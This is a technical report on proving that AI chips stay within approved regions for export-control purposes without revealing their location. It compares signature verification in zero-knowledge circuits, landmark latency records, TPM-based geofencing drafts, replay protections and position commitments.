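An ECDSA public key is a point on an elliptic curve, and two such points can be added by a formula to get another. Checking a signature means multiplying points by numbers about 256 bits long, which takes hundreds of additions. The points' coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, but the numbers in a typical SNARK wrap around at a different prime. The circuit therefore has to emulate the curve's arithmetic by splitting each number into pieces, multiplying the pieces and range-checking the remainders. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, put the overhead at 40 to 100 times the number of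 operations.

Their solution is to build the proof system over the same field as the curve, which makes the imitation unnecessary. They use P-256, a curve standardized by the US government. The circuit starts from a public key *Q*, a fixed point *G*, the hash *e* of the message, and the two numbers *r* and *s* that make up the signature. It reconstructs a point *R*, whose horizontal coordinate is *r*, and checks that

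*e* × *G* + *r* × *Q* − *s* × *R* = 0

where 0 is the curve's neutral point. The standard method divides by *s*, and this form avoids the division. The circuit goes through the bits of *e*, *r* and *s* together. At each step it doubles a running total and adds one of eight combinations of the three points, which it selects with one bit from each number. The prover supplies all the intermediate totals as hints, so the circuit can check the steps side by side instead of one after another.

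The proof has two parts. The prover first runs a fast protocol that checks the circuit layer by layer. This protocol would reveal private data on its own, so the prover masks its messages with random numbers. It then uses a slower zero-knowledge proof to show that the unmasked messages would have convinced the verifier. The slower proof covers only these messages and the private inputs, not every intermediate value in the circuit. The system relies on hash functions and needs no secret setup.

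Google has released the system as an open-source library called Longfellow. The table shows the time in milliseconds to prove knowledge of valid signatures. The 2024 figures are from Frigo and shelat, and the 2026 figures are from *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026).

| Signatures | Server, 2024 | Pixel 6 Pro phone, 2024 | Mac with M4 chip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 | 80.5 | 16.7 |
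| 2 | 87.0 | 120.0 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 110.0 | 152.0 | 38.3 |

Part of the improvement comes from the faster computer, and Frigo and colleagues attribute a gain of more than 20% to better algorithms. For comparison, Google (2025) reports that a signature proof with an older Circom circuit takes 140 seconds on one processor core. That circuit also needs 973 MB of setup data. In-circuit signatures are therefore no longer the obstacle they seemed to be in 2024.

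Longfellow is also becoming an established tool. Frigo and shelat have submitted a specification to the IETF, which develops internet standards (*Longfellow ZK*, 2026). ISRG, a US nonprofit, has written a second, compatible implementation, and the European Union plans to include the method in its age-verification system as an experimental feature.

### The cost of hashing and parsing

ECDSA signs a hash of the message, so the circuit must also hash the record. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, and Frigo and shelat count 29,725 constraints per block in the common constraint format. The signed part of the latency record is 180 bytes and fits into three blocks, so hashing it takes about 90,000 constraints.

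Hashing is faster in a field made for bits than in the field of the curve, so Frigo and shelat also describe a proof in two parts, one for each field. A dishonest prover could use one hash in the signature check and another in the hashing part. To prevent this, the prover first commits to the hash *e* and to its share of a secret key. The verifier then adds its own random share, which gives two numbers *a* and *b*, and both parts must produce the same value of *a* × *e* + *b*. Two different hashes would almost certainly give different values.

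The format of the signed data can affect proving time even more than the signatures do. Frigo and shelat tested a fixed-format ID credential of 183 bytes, almost the same size as the latency record. Its structure is also similar, with one signature by the issuer, one by the user's device, and a start and end time. Proving that its holder was over 18 took 332 milliseconds on a server and 470 on a phone, and the proof was 291 kilobytes. The same kind of proof for a mobile driving license of up to 2,231 bytes, in a flexible format, took 1,150 milliseconds on the server.

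Frigo and shelat attribute most of the time for the driving license to hashing, but eid-privacy's *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025) identifies parsing, or finding each field in the document, as the most demanding step. A short record with every field in a fixed place needs little hashing or parsing.

Crescent, a competing system from Microsoft, does much of its work in advance. According to eid-privacy, this preparation takes 140 seconds and 1.1 GB for a mobile driving license, but it is done only once per license. Preparing in advance would help little with latency records, because the operator uses each record for a single proof.

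### What AI chips actually sign

Longfellow's published timings are for P-256, but Nvidia's hardware generally uses a larger curve. Nvidia's documentation lists ECDSA on P-384, with the hash function SHA-384, for the components that sign measurements in its switch systems, and Nvidia (2025) lists the same combination for network devices. Nvidia's GPUs probably use it too.

Frigo and shelat's method should also work for P-384, but checking a signature should take three to four times as long as on P-256. The numbers are 1.5 times as long, so each multiplication takes about 2.25 times as much work, and there are 1.5 times as many steps. If the landmarks also signed with P-384, the circuit could check all the signatures in one field.

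A GPU signs more than a nonce. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing system, describes a signed attestation report that contains measurements of the GPU's state and data identifying its firmware and driver. Nvidia's software verifies the report's signature and checks that its nonce matches the request. A circuit that did the same would have to hash the whole report and find the nonce in it. Location checks need new firmware anyway, so the update could add a short signed reply for them.

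A regulator could list chips by their attestation keys or by their permanent identity keys. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. Updating the measured firmware would therefore change the key and make the regulator's list out of date. The permanent identity key, which Nvidia certifies, is better suited to the list, but someone would then have to check the certificates that link it to the attestation key.

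### Letting the landmark check the chip

Avellar and Grunewald already expect landmarks to verify the chips' replies and record the results. If the landmark checks the chip's certificates and signature and writes the chip's permanent identity into the record, the circuit only has to check the landmark's signature. This halves the number of signatures the circuit must check and avoids any problem with P-384 or long attestation reports. The record is also shorter because it no longer needs to include the chip's signature.

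If the landmark checks the chip's signature instead of the circuit, the regulator has to trust the landmark only slightly more. A landmark that would accept a false signature could just as easily record a false time, which is enough to defeat the proof. Checking the chip's signature in the circuit helps mainly when someone has stolen a landmark's signing key but can't get the chip to sign. It adds little against an operator that still controls its smuggled chip, because that operator can always get the chip to sign.

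### Signing a commitment

If the landmark signs a commitment to the record instead of the record itself, the circuit doesn't have to check that signature either. The operator sends the commitment and signature to the regulator, which checks the signature with ordinary software. The circuit then only has to show that the hidden record matches the commitment. This is Bogdanov and colleagues' method for car trips, with the commitment's random number added to the hash.

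The landmarks are new servers with their own software, so they can use Poseidon for the commitment. Each record then adds only a few hundred constraints, compared with 90,000 for SHA-256 hashing or millions for an ECDSA signature in a general-purpose SNARK.

The drawback is that the regulator needs the landmark's public key to check the signature, so it learns which landmark took part. How much this reveals about the chip's location depends on how far the landmark is from the border. If the operator has to rule out China, a signature from Kuala Lumpur shows only that the chip is within about 1,900 km of the city. If it has to rule out Indonesia with that landmark alone, the signature shows that the chip is within 110 km.

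Even in the easy case, the operator's choice can reveal something about the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald propose putting landmarks in or near major data-center hubs and having each chip contact the nearest one. Under that rule, a visible signature from a landmark in Johor would effectively reveal that the chip is in Johor. It wouldn't identify the building, but there could be few candidates.

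All landmarks could share one signing key, with the landmark's number hidden inside the commitment. But then anyone who stole the key from one landmark could forge records for all of them.

It would be safer for every operator to submit signed commitments from the same ten landmarks, wherever its chips are. The regulator would then see signatures from the same ten landmarks for every chip. The region certificate allows a weight of zero, so the operator can privately ignore landmarks too far away to help. Even with the additional hashing and larger certificates, the circuit would stay below about 20,000 constraints for a border with 50 lines. The approach only works if all ten landmarks are reachable, so the rules would need to allow for outages.

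If the regulator obtained the landmarks' logs, it could also use a visible commitment to find the measurement's record and read the time. When the chip's key is public, though, it could find the record by that key whichever method the operator used.

### Using signatures designed for proofs

A designer can also adapt the signature to the proof, rather than the proof to the signature as Frigo and shelat do, by using Poseidon as the hash function and a curve whose coordinates are in the SNARK's own field. Checking such a signature takes only a few thousand constraints. The landmark stays hidden, as it does with an ordinary signature in the circuit, and the proof can be as short as 200 bytes.

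This would be hard to introduce on chips because it would require new firmware, and perhaps new hardware if the part of the chip that protects the key supports only standard curves. Frigo and shelat encountered this problem with phones, whose secure hardware supports only older standard schemes such as RSA and ECDSA, so they worked with ECDSA. BBS+, a signature scheme made for private credentials, needs only 10.2 milliseconds per proof in their test, but it wouldn't work with existing phones either.

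If the landmark checks the chip's signature, however, only the landmarks need the new scheme, and the chips can keep using ECDSA. The landmarks' operators might have to give up standard key-storage hardware. Frigo and shelat found that many ID issuers have security modules that support only RSA or ECDSA.

### When signatures have to resist quantum computers

Large quantum computers could break Groth16 proofs and elliptic-curve signatures, including ECDSA and proof-friendly schemes. Frigo and colleagues consider it irresponsible to deploy new elliptic-curve cryptography in 2026 where alternatives exist.

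Longfellow's own proofs rely only on SHA-256, which quantum computers are not expected to break. But quantum-resistant signatures are harder to check in a circuit. On the Mac, proving knowledge of one signature in ML-DSA, the main new US standard, took 858 milliseconds, about 51 times as long as for ECDSA. Three landmark signatures would take roughly 2.6 seconds, which is still practical for a daily check.

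With a signed commitment, the signature stays outside the circuit, so the landmarks could switch to ML-DSA without slowing the proof. The proof over the commitment could then use a hash-based system such as Longfellow.

### Estimates for three records

The table gives estimates for a proof over three latency records and a region with 50 border lines. They are calculated from the published figures for individual parts, and nobody has measured them on a complete circuit.

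| What the circuit checks | Proving time | Proof size | Regulator sees the landmarks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ECDSA signatures, at 4 million constraints each | 2 minutes | 200 bytes | No |
| Six ECDSA signatures, with Longfellow | 0.3 to 1 second | up to 0.9 MB | No |
| Three landmark ECDSA signatures, with Longfellow | 0.2 seconds | a few hundred kB | No |
| Three signed commitments | under 0.3 seconds | 200 bytes | Yes |
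| Three proof-friendly landmark signatures | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds | 200 bytes | No |

The two-minute estimate assumes that time and memory grow in proportion to the number of constraints, as they roughly do in Ernstberger and colleagues' measurements. That proof would also need more than 20 GB of memory. For six signatures with Longfellow, the upper value is triple the time for the 183-byte credential, and the lower value is the sum of the separate server timings for signatures and for hashing in the faster field. Chip signatures on P-384 would add a few tenths of a second. The Longfellow rows leave out the region certificate and the lookup in the landmark list, which should both add little time.

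All these options except the two-minute case are fast enough for thousands of chips. The best choice for existing hardware is probably to let the landmarks check the chips and to verify the landmarks' ECDSA signatures with Longfellow. This approach hides the landmarks and needs no unusual signature scheme, and its larger proofs hardly matter to a regulator. If all operators submit commitments from the same landmarks, signed commitments are a simpler alternative.

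### Other sources of authentic location

Each source of authentic coordinates that Ernstberger and colleagues suggest needs a similar link between a signature and a measurement, but lacks part of it.

In Apple's "Find My" network, passing iPhones encrypt their location reports with the lost device's public key. The device's owner also knows this key, so an operator could encrypt a made-up position with it, and the result would decrypt correctly. The proof would therefore also have to show that the report came from Apple's servers, which try to keep out fabricated reports.

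The third party that vouches for a web service's answer could also vouch for the records of a landmark that doesn't sign them. But this would add another party to trust, and a landmark built for chips can sign its own records.

Galileo uses an ECDSA signature to authenticate a root key. The receiver uses this key to check a chain of further keys, which authenticate the satellites' messages. These messages contain the satellites' positions and the time. The receiver calculates its own position from the signals' arrival times, which no signature covers, so an accomplice can forward genuine signals to a prover elsewhere.

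Ernstberger and colleagues leave open how the verifier can ensure that obtaining the location and computing the proof happen in one inseparable step.

Latency records make it harder to fake a chip's location by relaying messages. If an accomplice in Kuala Lumpur forwards a landmark's nonce to a chip in Shanghai, the round-trip time measured by the landmark includes the extra travel in both directions, so the circle of possible chip positions grows until it contains Shanghai. The signed reply also identifies the chip. The operator can therefore compute the proof hours later on a different computer without weakening the evidence of where the chip was during the time window.

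## Tying a region proof to one machine and one moment

A finished region proof is a file, so the operator can send it again next week or submit it for a different chip. It will still pass the regulator's check unless something ties it to one machine and one request. A security chip in the machine can do this by signing the proof together with a fresh nonce. Alternatively, the circuit's designer can make the machine's identity and the nonce public inputs, so that the proof is valid only for that identity and nonce. An IETF draft relies on the security chip, and Ootani's analysis of proximity proofs gives reasons to use the public inputs as well.

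### An individual draft

*Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) proposes V-GAP (Verifiable Geofencing Attestation Profile), a data format for showing that a server is inside an approved area. Its authors, who work at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle and Aryaka, are concerned with rules about where companies keep data, not with export controls. India's central bank, for example, requires payment companies to store payment data only in India. Under V-GAP, a server would get the credentials for handling such data only after showing that it is in the right place and runs approved software.

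In *RATS WG Presentation*, slides for an IETF meeting that month, Krishnan and colleagues asked the working group on remote attestation to adopt the design as a future standard. A May revision by Krishnan and colleagues introduced the name V-PEA. The latest revision, *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, June 2026), has an additional author from Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, and a much longer discussion of security, but the signed data is nearly the same as in March.

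V-PEA is an individual IETF draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no working group has adopted this one. The IETF's remote attestation group gave it ten minutes at its July meeting, according to the *RATS Agenda* (2026). The draft expires on December 15, 2026, unless the authors renew it.

### What the security chip signs

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip that usually sits on a server's motherboard. It holds an attestation key and a set of registers that record which software the server has started. Programs cannot write a value of their choice into these registers. They can only ask the TPM to extend one:

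new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

While the server starts up, each program hashes the next one and has the TPM extend a register before handing over control. If someone has altered a program, the register ends up with a different value and keeps it until the next restart.

The TPM can sign its current register values together with a short piece of data that the caller supplies. The result is a quote. In V-PEA, the supplied data is a hash of seven items:

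| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | The public half of the TPM's key |
| Sensor identifier | A hash of the TPM's key and, for example, a GPS receiver's serial number |
| Proof hash | The SHA-256 hash of the region proof |
| Privacy setting | Whether the server sends a zero-knowledge proof or plain coordinates |
| Nonce | A fresh value from the party that will act on the result |
| Timestamp | The server's own time, in seconds |
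| Software digest | A hash of the program that assembles the evidence |

If a regulator used this format, a check would work as follows:

1. The regulator sends the server a nonce.
2. A program on the server gets a position from a GPS receiver or a mobile modem and makes a proof that it lies inside the approved region.
3. The program stores the proof at a web address and computes its hash.
4. The TPM signs a quote over its registers and the hash of the seven items.
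5. The program sends the regulator the items, the quote and the web address.
6. The regulator downloads the proof, checks that it has the stated hash, and verifies it. It also checks the quote's signature, recomputes the hash of the seven items, and compares the registers with the values for approved software.

If someone copies a proof from one server's evidence into another's, the regulator rejects the evidence because the second server's quote covers a different proof hash. Changing the nonce or the timestamp also causes a mismatch. A matching quote therefore shows that a particular TPM signed for this proof in answer to this request.

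The TPM doesn't check the seven items, so it would sign a false timestamp or software digest. Only the registers contain something the TPM has recorded itself, so the regulator has to compare them with the approved values every time. Krishnan and colleagues list this comparison among the verifier's duties but omit it from their step-by-step procedure for checking a quote.

Another problem for export controls is that a TPM identifies a server and not the AI chips inside it. An operator could remove the chips, ship them to Shanghai and leave the server in Malaysia to answer the regulator's requests. To cover the chips, the evidence would need to include a reply from each chip, signed with that chip's own attestation key.

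### Genuine quotes for false positions

Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM will sign whatever the sensor provides, including a faked position, and they forbid verifiers from relying on the TPM alone as evidence of location. Approved software therefore does not protect against false GPS signals, which could also fool the Estonian tracker.

The sensor identifier doesn't prevent this, because it is only a hash of some numbers, and a program that has those numbers can compute it with the receiver unplugged. The draft assumes that someone has established the sensor's integrity separately, for example through a hardware inventory.

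If the server sends plain coordinates, the quote at least covers them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the quote covers only the proof, and nothing in the evidence commits to the hidden position or to the sensor's reading. The program that reads the sensor and passes the result to the prover links the position to the reading. For latency records, a signature checked inside the circuit provides this link, whereas V-PEA depends on the program being written to pass on the true reading and on nobody having altered it.

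To make false readings harder, the draft suggests four levels of trust, as an example of a policy that a verifier could adopt:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | One position from unauthenticated satellite signals |
| Medium | Several satellite systems with checks for anomalies, or a position from a mobile phone company alone |
| High | Authenticated satellite signals, or medium-level satellite evidence plus the phone company |
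| Highest | Authenticated satellite signals, the phone company and checks for anomalies |

The reasoning is that satellite and mobile signals travel by different routes, so an attacker would have to fake both at once. This is sensible for a delivery van or a phone but less useful in a data center, where satellite signals often don't arrive. An operator could install a rooftop antenna, but would then control the cable between the antenna and the server.

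The phone company's evidence is also weak because the company currently signs only the location data, without the nonce or the timestamp. For plain coordinates, the signed data is a latitude, a longitude and an accuracy. As with the tracker's signed positions, an operator could save one statement in Malaysia and reuse it after the server has left.

In the draft, the location data for a zero-knowledge proof consists of the proof's web address and the name of the proof system. If a phone company signed this data, as in the draft's example, its signature would be no evidence that the hidden coordinates are right. A better design would have the company sign a commitment to the position together with the nonce, and have the circuit check that the proof uses the committed position.

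### The proof system and the prototype

V-PEA currently allows one proof system, Plonky2, which relies on hash functions and needs no secret setup. Krishnan and colleagues regard mistakes in the circuit as the main danger, because a rounding error or a mix-up between coordinate systems could produce proofs that are mathematically valid but wrong about the location. They require an independent audit of the circuit before anyone uses it. They don't specify the circuit's public inputs or its geometry, which could be a polygon or a grid of hexagons.

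They also consider zero-knowledge proofs unnecessary for servers in known data centers, because the address is often public, and recommend plain coordinates instead. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. But an operator with several thousand advanced chips may want to conceal which building holds them, and coordinates would reveal this even if the building already appears on a public map.

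The draft's prototype is open-source software. According to the draft, it makes TPM quotes and Plonky2 location proofs, and automated tests run the whole process from the quote to the final decision. The draft gives no proving times. The prototype can take its position from a mobile network or GPS, and otherwise falls back on a configuration file. The file is useful for a demonstration, but a real system would have to leave it out because an operator could enter false coordinates.

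### An old proof with a new quote

Even if the sensor reports the correct position, a TPM quote doesn't show when the server made the proof. Suppose the proof's only public input is the approved region. On Monday, the regulator sends a nonce to a server in Malaysia. The server makes a valid proof, and the operator keeps a copy. The operator then flies the server to Shanghai, where it receives a new nonce on Friday. The TPM signs a quote over Friday's nonce, Friday's timestamp and the hash of Monday's proof.

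Every check succeeds, because the proof is valid and matches the stated hash, and the quote is genuine and fresh. Krishnan and colleagues require verifiers to reject proofs with an old timestamp, but the timestamp is part of the evidence accompanying the proof, and the proof itself is undated unless the circuit includes a date.

Approved software could prevent the reuse of an old proof by always making a new one, but the regulator would then depend on the operator being unable to run any other program that can use the TPM without changing the registers. Making the nonce a public input removes this dependence, because a proof made with Monday's nonce fails when the regulator checks it against Friday's. The server has to wait for the nonce before making the proof, and then have the TPM sign the proof's hash.

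### Why the nonce alone may not be enough

Ootani studied this kind of reuse in Zairn, software for attaching digital content to real places. Users must prove they are nearby to unlock a piece of content, called a drop. Several drops can share a place, so a proof that someone is within 50 meters of a café doesn't show which of the café's drops it is meant to unlock.

Ootani distinguishes four weaknesses. A proof may not specify its purpose, so a user can submit it for another drop at the same place. The software may check the purpose outside the proof, where an attacker can bypass the check or a programmer can get it wrong. The other two weaknesses are false GPS positions and the missing range check in the early prototype.

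Adding a nonce to the public inputs stops a user from reusing a proof in a later session. But to save time, a server might issue one nonce for everything a user unlocks within a minute. Two drops at the same place then have identical public inputs (coordinates, radius, time period and nonce), so a valid proof for one is also valid for the other. Ootani points out that no verifier can tell which drop the user made the proof for, even with unlimited computing power.

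The solution is to add a public input that differs between the drops. In Ootani's design, the server computes

*C* = hash(drop's identity, policy version, time period)

*N* = hash(nonce)

and the proof has *C*, *N* and the time period among its public inputs. The verifier accepts the proof only if all three match the values issued for that drop. Changing any of them afterward makes the proof invalid.

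For AI chips, the equivalent mistake would be to send an operator one nonce a day for all its chips and leave the chip's key out of the public inputs. The operator could then reuse a single proof about a chip in Malaysia for chips it had smuggled to Shanghai. The proof over latency records described earlier avoids this because its public inputs include both the regulator's nonce and the chip's key.

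### Checks outside the proof

A server could instead sign a token that contains the drop's identity and a fresh nonce, and ask the user to submit it with the proof. This doesn't work if nothing links the proof to the token. An attacker can request a genuine token for a second drop and submit it with an old proof for the first. Both are valid, so the server can't detect that they don't belong together.

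V-PEA's quote is better than such a token because it covers the proof's hash, so nobody can swap the proof after the TPM has signed. But the quote comes from the operator's own server, and an operator that can make the TPM sign for a program of its choice can combine any old proof with any new nonce.

Ootani also tested a system that issues a separate nonce for every request and records which drop each nonce belongs to. It resisted reuse only if the server also compared the nonce's hash with the proof's public input. A version without this comparison passed ordinary functional tests but was still vulnerable. The safe version took 110 lines of server code and had six ways to fail, compared with 20 lines and one way to fail for the design that puts the drop's identity in the public inputs.

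In another test, Ootani made proofs for groups of 5, 10 and 20 drops at one place and tried every proof on every other drop in its group. All the attempts succeeded with a shared nonce and no *C*, and none succeeded with *C*. The three additional public inputs had no measurable effect on proving time, which was 76.00 milliseconds with them and 76.12 without. By comparison, replacing the prototype's faulty arithmetic added about 35 milliseconds.

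Separate nonces made unlocking slower because each one required another exchange with the server. Unlocking ten drops took about 1.9 seconds with separate nonces, compared with 0.9 seconds for a shared nonce with *C*. A regulator that checks a chip a few times a week can ignore that delay and use both protections.

Neither protection stops an attacker from making a new proof with false coordinates. In Zairn, the coordinates of every drop are public, and an attacker who enters them as their own position gets a distance of zero. Anyone can therefore make a valid proof for the right drop, with the right nonce, from anywhere. Ootani leaves this problem to a separate check on the sensor. The server also has to issue the right values, because the circuit doesn't compute *C* and would accept the same value for two different drops.

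### From a polygon to a jurisdiction

If a regulator changes the approved region, a proof made for the old one should stop working. The proof therefore needs to identify its region, much as *C* identifies the policy version. V-PEA's signed items include no field for the region, so the proof has to specify it through a public input or a circuit that works for only one polygon.

Even then, the proof shows only that a position is inside a given polygon. Krishnan and colleagues note that their draft doesn't explain how to get from "inside polygon P" to "in jurisdiction X". Someone with the authority to do so has to keep the list of polygons up to date. They leave all this to future work.

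*Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), another individual IETF draft, covers what the verifier reports afterward. The proposed format has fields for the country, the state or province, and the city, so the party that acts on the result never needs to see coordinates. Richardson argues that the legal jurisdiction often matters more than the position. The format can also mark exclaves such as Nahwa, a piece of the United Arab Emirates inside a piece of Oman that is itself surrounded by the Emirates.

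A consulate remains part of the host country's territory, although local authorities need permission to enter much of it. Richardson's draft incorrectly describes the South Korean consulate in Los Angeles as usually being in Korea for legal purposes. A database that followed this example would map a server there to the wrong country.

Neither draft would settle which evidence is good enough. In a May 2026 message to the working group's mailing list, *what/where to work o geographic/positional remote attestation*, Richardson wrote that the IETF would not debate or endorse evaluation methods. Whoever acts on a result has to decide whether to trust the verifier's method.

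This gap is smaller for export controls than for data rules because the agency that enforces the controls can publish its own polygons, though it still has to keep them current. In December 2020, for example, US export rules stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination from mainland China. A regulator with a list of approved polygons might have had to remove one, even though no border had moved. If the approved region is a public input, as in the proof over latency records, every proof for the old list fails after such a change.

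### Using latency records as the evidence

Krishnan and colleagues want V-PEA to accept different kinds of location evidence, including timed messages. They consider it compatible with SovCert, a project that proposes a network of landmarks, which it calls anchors. They add that SovCert appears to be the work of a single organization, without broad outside review. A landmark's signed measurement could accompany the other evidence, just as a phone company's statement could.

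That would disclose the measurement to the regulator. To keep it private, the operator would keep the latency records to itself and put only the hash of a zero-knowledge proof about them in V-PEA's proof-hash field. The format currently lists only Plonky2, so it would need a new entry for the proof system. Longfellow would fit the draft's rules because it needs no secret setup. With Groth16, the designers would have to document whom the regulator must trust to have destroyed the setup's secret.

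The TPM would matter much less in this version. The circuit checks the landmarks' signatures, so a dishonest program couldn't invent a measurement, and a TPM quote would add only evidence about the server's software.

The drafts leave the details of timing for later. The March version lists open questions, including how to attach timing evidence, how to handle relayed messages or moved landmarks, and what to do when landmarks give conflicting measurements. The June version still leaves relay attacks and moved landmarks to future documents. The region certificate partly addresses conflicting measurements, because it rejects circles that have no common point and can require two certificates that share no landmarks.

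Krishnan and colleagues also suggest using a few servers in a data center as location anchors for the rest. Precise timing over the local network could show that the other servers are close to these anchors. Richardson says that a 1-nanosecond round trip through fiber, for example, would put two machines within 1 meter of each other. The actual limit is tighter, at 10 cm for the speed of light in fiber and 15 cm in a vacuum. Network equipment adds far more than a nanosecond, but even an unexplained delay of 1 microsecond would add only 150 meters to the circle's radius.

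Such local timing could reduce the number of measurements over the internet, since distant landmarks would need to time only the anchors. But the regulator would have to trust the anchors' clocks and signing keys, which would be in the operator's building. If the anchors are compromised, the operator could move the other chips abroad and have the anchors sign false local timings. Timing each chip directly from the distant landmarks avoids this problem.

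## Hiding the position from those who measure it

A proof over latency records hides the round-trip times from the regulator, but not from the landmarks that measured them. *Location Privacy of Distance Bounding Protocols* (Rasmussen and Čapkun, 2008) showed that timed exchanges leak distance and location even to an eavesdropper, and that several obvious countermeasures are insufficient. *Location Leakage in Distance Bounding* (Mitrokotsa, Onete and Vaudenay, 2013) proved that no such protocol with a beginning or an end can fully hide a location, although careful settings can protect it against weaker adversaries. The beginning leaks information because a chip that waits for a challenge before sending anything reveals its distance with its first reply.

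*Private Proofs of When and Where*, a January 2026 paper by Girish, Gluch and colleagues, describes how a device could also hide its position from the landmarks, which the paper calls verifiers. The device sends replies on the same schedule wherever it is, and encrypts them so that the landmarks can't tell which reply is real. The work is theoretical, with no implementation.

### Position commitments

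A position commitment fixes a hidden place and time, rather than a hidden number as an ordinary commitment does. A prover can make one only for a place where it or an accomplice actually was.

The chip and the landmarks start with a finite list of candidate points, each of which is a place and a moment. The chip will be at one of them. They then go through these steps:

1. One landmark opens the session by broadcasting the public settings of an ordinary commitment scheme.
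2. The chip picks a secret encryption key and sends every landmark a commitment to it, timed to arrive at a fixed moment.
3. For each candidate point, every landmark sends out its part of a challenge, timed so that all the parts reach that place at the chosen moment.
4. At its real position, the chip combines the parts into an answer, encrypts the answer and sends it to all the landmarks.
5. For every other candidate point, the chip works out when each landmark would expect an answer from there, and sends an encrypted dummy that arrives exactly then.
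6. The landmarks record the encrypted replies and their arrival times.

Each landmark receives one reply per candidate point and could have calculated in advance when each reply would arrive. It could even have produced a record that looks the same by encrypting dummies under its own key. The record therefore reveals nothing to the landmark about where the chip is, as long as the encryption is secure.

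The operator commits to one key before the challenges go out, which prevents it from cheating by switching keys afterward. Once the session is over, it can learn the challenges and calculate the correct answer for any point. With some ciphers, it could then find another key that turns an old dummy into that answer.

### Three points on a line

Suppose landmarks A and B are at the two ends of a 600 km line, and signals travel at 300 km per millisecond. The candidate points are 150, 300 and 450 km from A, all at 10 milliseconds after the session opens. The chip is at the first point. Times in the table are in milliseconds.

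| Candidate point | Challenge leaves A | Challenge leaves B | Reply due at A | Reply due at B | Chip sends to A | Chip sends to B | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Real answer |
| 300 km | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 | Dummy |
| 450 km | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 9.0 | Dummy |

Both landmarks receive replies at 10.5, 11.0 and 11.5, and would receive them at the same times if the chip were at 300 or 450 km. Two of the dummies leave the chip before the parts of the challenges meet at 10.0, which is possible because a dummy doesn't depend on the challenge.

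A real answer depends on the challenge, so the chip can't fake one for another point. To answer as if it were at 300 km, the chip needs B's part of the challenge, which leaves B at 9.0 ms and reaches the chip at 10.5 ms. The answer would reach A on time, at 11.0 ms, but would reach B at 12.0 ms, which is 1 ms late.

The commitment to the key has a fixed arrival time for the same reason as the replies. The longest trip between a candidate point and a landmark takes 1.5 milliseconds, so the commitment is due at both landmarks at 3.0 milliseconds. This leaves enough time for the settings to reach any candidate point and for the commitment to travel back.

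Suppose the border is 400 km from A, so that the first two points, at 150 and 300 km, are in the approved region. Opening the commitment would disclose the chip's position and key. The chip instead proves in zero knowledge that it knows a key that matches the commitment and decrypts the recorded replies to a correct, on-time answer for exactly one candidate point, and that this point is one of the first two. This shows the landmarks that the chip is in the approved region without revealing which of the two points it is at.

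The list of candidate points can be larger than the approved region, so the regulator can choose the region after the session. A chip could commit to its position every day, and its operator could prove months later that the chip was not in a certain country on a certain date. Girish and colleagues give the example of a suspect who proves to a judge that they were not near a crime scene, without disclosing where they were.

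### The main theorem

Girish and colleagues prove that a zero-knowledge proof of position exists under the following conditions:

- The region consists of a finite number of candidate points.
- There are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, even for a quantum computer. These are enough to build the encryption, the commitment and the zero-knowledge proof.
- There is a secure protocol for proving presence at one known point. It must consist of one challenge and one immediate reply, the reply must be ordinary data rather than a quantum state, and the protocol must work for any point in the area that the landmarks surround.
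- The landmarks follow the rules, although they may study everything they receive.

Hiding the position weakens the security guarantee, because the bound on a cheater's chance of success is the bound for one known point multiplied by the number of candidate points. If the bound for one known point is one in a million, the bound for 1,000 candidate points is one in a thousand. The designer therefore has to start from a stronger single-point protocol.

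The proof shows that anyone who can fake a position commitment can also cheat in the single-point protocol. A cryptographer would normally prove this by running the cheater's program ahead until it reveals its key, then using the key to decrypt its answers. That fails here because the cheater may consist of several devices hundreds of kilometers apart, whose messages take time to reach each other. Girish and colleagues instead give their hypothetical attacker the key from the start, which is unusual but makes the argument valid.

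### Why ordinary messages fail against colluding devices

The single-point protocol is the difficult case. In the example, a lone chip at 150 km can't reply as if it were at 300 km, because its reply would reach B too late. But a second device near B can supply the missing reply.

Suppose the operator has devices at 150 and 450 km but nothing at 300 km. A's part of the challenge reaches the device at 150 km at 9.5. That device keeps a copy and forwards the part to the device at 450 km, where it arrives at 10.5. B's part travels the opposite way, reaching the device at 450 km at 9.5 and the device at 150 km at 10.5. At 10.5, each device has both parts and calculates the same answer. The device at 150 km replies to A and the device at 450 km replies to B. Both replies arrive at 11.0, exactly when replies from 300 km would.

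*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no protocol with ordinary messages can securely verify a position against colluding devices. This holds even if the devices can't solve certain hard mathematical problems, because they only have to copy and forward messages and do the same calculation as an honest prover. The paper also gives a protocol that is secure against devices that can't store everything the landmarks send, but some of the same researchers later called this assumption hard to justify in practice.

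Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* that, in a symmetrical setup with two landmarks, the cheaters must still stay within an ellipsoid whose foci are the landmarks. Spare time in the deadlines makes the ellipsoid larger. If the whole ellipsoid is inside Malaysia, ordinary messages are enough to show that at least one device is in Malaysia, though not where.

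### What quantum messages add

The attack depends on keeping one copy of the challenge while forwarding another. Quantum position verification uses the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem).

*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) describes a simple version. A sends a qubit, for example a single photon that carries one bit in its polarization. B sends the basis, which specifies how to measure the qubit. The prover measures the qubit in that basis to get A's bit, then sends the bit to both landmarks. Measuring in the wrong basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.

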